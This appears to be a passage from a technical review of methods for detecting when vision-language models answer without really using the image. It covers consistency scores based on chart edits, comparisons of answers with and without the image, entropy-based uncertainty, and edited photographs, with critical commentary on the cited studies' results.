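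Khanbayov and Kurban combine the results of the edits into the Equivariance-Consistency Score (ECS), the fraction of edits after which the model gives the expected answer. The score starts from the model's own first answer, so it needs no labels. They treat an answer as unreliable if its score falls below a threshold, such as 0.5.

One of the edits is always a zoom, which changes the range of the axis but not the answer. It serves as a control, but it also counts towards the score. A constant "40" passes the zoom and fails the two numerical edits, so it scores 1/3, below the threshold of 0.5. If the only edits are the zoom and a swap of Japan and Brazil, a constant "Japan" fails the swap but still scores 1/2, which is enough to pass. Leaving the zoom out of the average would fix this.

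### Testing the edits on wrong but stable answers

Khanbayov and Kurban tested the score on 900 questions about computer-generated charts, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and redrew each chart in eight other styles. The model was right on 84% of the questions where at least three quarters of its answers on the restyled charts agreed, and on only 36% of the rest. Restyling therefore detects many errors. But the model was wrong on 97 questions where these answers agreed, which is over a third of its errors.

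The researchers compared how many of these 97 errors each signal detected when its threshold was set to also flag about 14% of correct answers. Some signals were tested on fewer cases.

| Signal | What varies | Stable errors flagged | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECS | Content of the chart | 53.6% | 97 |
| Probability of the model's words | Nothing | 25.8% | 97 |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated samples | 25.6% | 39 |
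| Self-consistency | Repeated samples | 23.1% | 39 |
| Joint rewording and restyling | Wording and style | 0% | 10 |
| Restyling | Style | 0%, by selection | 97 |

A signal unrelated to correctness would flag about 14% of the errors, so the two methods based on repeated samples did only slightly better than chance. ECS did much better but still missed nearly half the errors.

The zero for joint rewording and restyling is weak evidence. A method that catches a quarter of such errors would find none in a sample of ten about 6% of the time. Four of the seven answers that the joint method compares come from restyling alone, and the researchers chose the cases because their answers were stable under restyling.

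The paper contradicts itself in two places. It gives 14% as the false-alarm rate of ECS at a threshold of 0.5, but an appendix reports 4.0% at that threshold on two of the three sets of 300 questions. Both can be right only if the rate on the remaining set was about a third. According to the text, restyling also separates right answers from wrong ones better than ECS does, but in the results table ECS does better, with a right answer scoring higher than a wrong one about 88% of the time, compared with 79% for restyling.

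Results for the individual edits support the broad prediction that numerical edits should detect more of these errors than swaps or zooms.

| Edit | What should happen to the answer | Stable errors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Stay the same | 13 of 97 |
| Swap two labels | Swap, if it is one of them | 2 of 31 |
| Delete the highest value | Become the runner-up | 4 of 24 |
| Add an amount | Rise by that amount | 48 of 64 |
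| Multiply | Grow by that factor | 57 of 64 |

If the two numerical edits covered the same 64 questions, as the equal totals suggest, then both edits exposed at least 41 of the same errors. Those errors can't be a pure offset or a pure scaling, because each of these would pass one of the two checks. A model that always gives the same answer would fail both checks, but so would one that misreads the original and edited charts in different ways. Counting how often the answer stayed exactly the same would help distinguish these cases.

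The average also hides large differences between chart types. ECS flagged all 37 stable errors on pie charts but only 1 of the 30 on grouped bar charts.

Part of the comparison is circular because the cases were chosen for their stability under restyling. Restyling must score zero on them, and a zoom is similar enough that it should score low too. To address this, the researchers took 200 wrong answers from three models without regard to stability and classified them by hand. They put 151 in the class αa + β and 49 in the class of confused labels. The edits detected 92% of the first class and 30% of the second.

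This check removes the circularity, but it is weak evidence about the form of the errors. Any single wrong number fits αa + β for some α and β, whatever caused it, which may be why no answer needed a third class. The authors also classified the answers themselves. The safer conclusion is that their edits detect wrong numbers much better than wrong labels.

These errors are misreadings of charts, and the experiment doesn't establish that any of them came from the language prior. None of the compared signals uses the answer the model gives without the chart. A constant answer would usually fail the numerical edits, as derived above, but failing them doesn't show that an answer was constant.

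A small test on real charts shows how the method could extend beyond generated ones. A separate model extracted the data from 218 published charts, and a program redrew each chart twice, once with the extracted values and once with those values doubled. GPT-4o's answers failed the check 47.5% of the time, but only 38.7% were wrong, so at least 19 correct answers failed. Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong on 23.3% of the questions and failed the check on 22.0%.

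Agreement across styles is also a risky target for training, because answers can become more stable across different images and less accurate at the same time. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own most common answer across eight restyled versions of each chart. On chart types left out of training, agreement rose in all five runs, while the accuracy of the most common answer fell by 10 to 27 percentage points. The study tested only one model with one training setup, and other researchers have reported gains from a similar method on natural images.

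### Comparing answers with and without the image

Removing an image, unlike editing its content, requires no knowledge of what it contains, so anyone can compare a model's answers with and without it. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to sort replies into three classes.

- A reply is mirage-like if the model gives the same answer without the image and uses similar words. The researchers require a cosine similarity above 0.7, which measures how much the vocabulary of the two replies overlaps.
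- It is non-mirage-like if, without the image, the model says that it is uncertain or can't answer.
- It is ambiguous if the model answers confidently without the image but gives a different answer or description with it.

Ben-Levi and colleagues call the label a "behavioral proxy" because the replies don't show how the model produced them. As with the similar test on chest X-rays, a model may read the right answer from the image and still guess the same answer without it.

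A different answer doesn't prove that the model used the image either. Adding any image changes the input, which alone may prompt a different guess, so the researchers keep an ambiguous class. A model that declines to answer without an image may also still ignore one when it is there.

The label can depend on the wording of the question. The researchers rewrote each question four times without changing its meaning. For Qwen3-32B-VL, they found hundreds of cases where the same image produced both mirage-like and non-mirage-like replies. In these cases, the wording affected whether the model reported that it lacked an image, so the label partly measures the model's tendency to report this.

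They then trained small classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal activity. A classifier that compared activity with and without the image was right up to 98% of the time. The label depends on whether the model declined to answer without the image, so some of this accuracy may come from recognising that refusal. Classifiers that used only activity with the image were much less accurate, mostly between 57% and 81% on the matched cases.

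Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing the distribution of answers to a type of question with and without images. They say that if the two don't differ meaningfully, the model is by definition not grounding its answers in the images. But a model could read the colours in all 100 banana photographs correctly, 80 yellow and 20 green, and without the photographs guess "yellow" 80% of the time and "green" 20% of the time. The two distributions would be identical, even though every answer it gave with a photograph depended on the colour. The comparison therefore has to match answers to individual photographs.

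A graded version of the comparison measures how much the image reduces the model's uncertainty. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, calculate

H(answer | masked image, question) − H(answer | image, question),

where H is the entropy of the model's predictions. The masked image lacks the regions that received the most attention while the model was answering. A large difference suggests that those regions made the model more certain. The full score combines this difference with the model's ordinary uncertainty.

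They tested the score on ViLP, which has images that fit common knowledge and images that contradict it. The table gives the percentage chance that each measure ranks a right answer as more reliable than a wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Measure | Fits knowledge: LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL | Contradicts it: LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary uncertainty | 83.2, 68.4 | 48.4, 44.5 |
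| Reduction due to the image | 60.9, 56.5 | 75.2, 63.0 |
| Combined score | 83.6, 68.1 | 70.4, 60.1 |

When the images contradicted common knowledge, the models' ordinary uncertainty did not help find their errors. Park and colleagues report that semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among repeated samples, also became substantially worse at finding errors on these images. This is more direct evidence that agreement is less informative where the language prior is wrong, at least for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the older model they used in that test.

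The reduction in uncertainty due to the image works better there because a model that relies on its prior stays confident when the relevant regions disappear. It works worse on typical images, where a model may read a yellow banana correctly but would have been nearly as sure without the image. A large reduction doesn't prove that the answer is right, since an image can also make a model confident in a misreading. The score needs no labels once it is set up, but the researchers adjusted its settings for each dataset. In one test, reusing settings from another dataset lowered performance by only about one percentage point.

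Internal signs that a model is processing an image can also mislead. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) measured how much the small model Gemma3-4B drew on the image at each stage of processing. The pattern was almost the same for an unrelated image as for the correct one. A model can evidently process an image without detecting that the image is unrelated to the question.

### Photographs need someone to check the edit

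Content edits avoid many of these ambiguities, but they are easiest when a program made the image. *VICO* (2026), which creates edited images for training, stores computer-generated scenes as lists of objects and their properties. If the question is how many red cubes there are, the program can turn one red cube blue, redraw the scene and lower the answer by one. For ordinary images, *VICO* edits only the regions outside the relevant objects, so the answer stays the same and a model that ignores the image would pass a check based on those edits.

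Editing a photograph to change the answer to a question about it takes more preparation. Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, used a neural network to remove objects from photographs and fill in the gaps. Removing an irrelevant object should leave the answer unchanged, and removing one of the objects being counted should lower the answer by one. The last row of the table shows what a deterministic blind model would have to score, and isn't from their tests.

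| Model | Answer changed after an irrelevant removal | Count didn't fall by one after a relevant removal |
|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Attention model | 7.9% | 78.4% |
| Modular network | 6.5% | 78.9% |
| Blind model | 0% | 100% |

The blind model would look most reliable on irrelevant removals and least reliable on relevant ones. The real models lowered their count by exactly one in 19% to 22% of cases, which a deterministic blind model can't do.

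In another 21% to 25% of cases, the models were wrong about the original photograph and right about the edited one. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that the edit had removed a misleading cue. But a fixed answer could produce the same result, since a model that always answers "2" becomes right when the edit removes one of three dogs.

Training on both kinds of edited photograph reduced the failure rate on relevant removals from 77–84% to 52–60%, with little change in accuracy on the original counting questions. A deterministic model that could not see the images would still fail every time, so the improvement must come from using them, though the models may also have learned to recognise traces of the editing.

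These tests relied on photographs in which people had already outlined the objects and answered the questions. For the counting edits, the researchers kept only photographs where the number of outlined objects matched the human answer. They also had three people check 4,960 of the removals of irrelevant objects, chosen from cases where at least one model had changed its answer. In 91% of these, all three agreed that the original answer still held. In the rest, the edit or an unclear question, rather than a fault in the model, may have caused the change.

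Current image editors make such changes easier to produce, but the tester still has to know how the edit affected the correct answer. If an editor leaves a banana yellow when the tester asked for green, a model that correctly answers "yellow" for both images will fail the test. Another vision-language model could check the edit, but it might share the first model's prior and report a green banana as yellow.

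Even a successful edit may reveal little about the original answer. If the edit turns a banana green, the expected answer is "green" whatever the model said before. A model that mistakes brown bananas for yellow ones but recognises green ones would pass this test on a brown banana, even though its first answer was wrong. Removing one of several bananas is a better test in this respect, because the expected count depends on the model's first answer.

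Whoever edits the image needs to know that the edit changed the correct answer in the intended way, but doesn't need to know the original answer. Almost anyone can confirm such a change in a count of bananas by looking, but confirming it in a chest X-ray takes someone who knows what the disease looks like. The check may therefore need the same expert as labelling the X-rays would.
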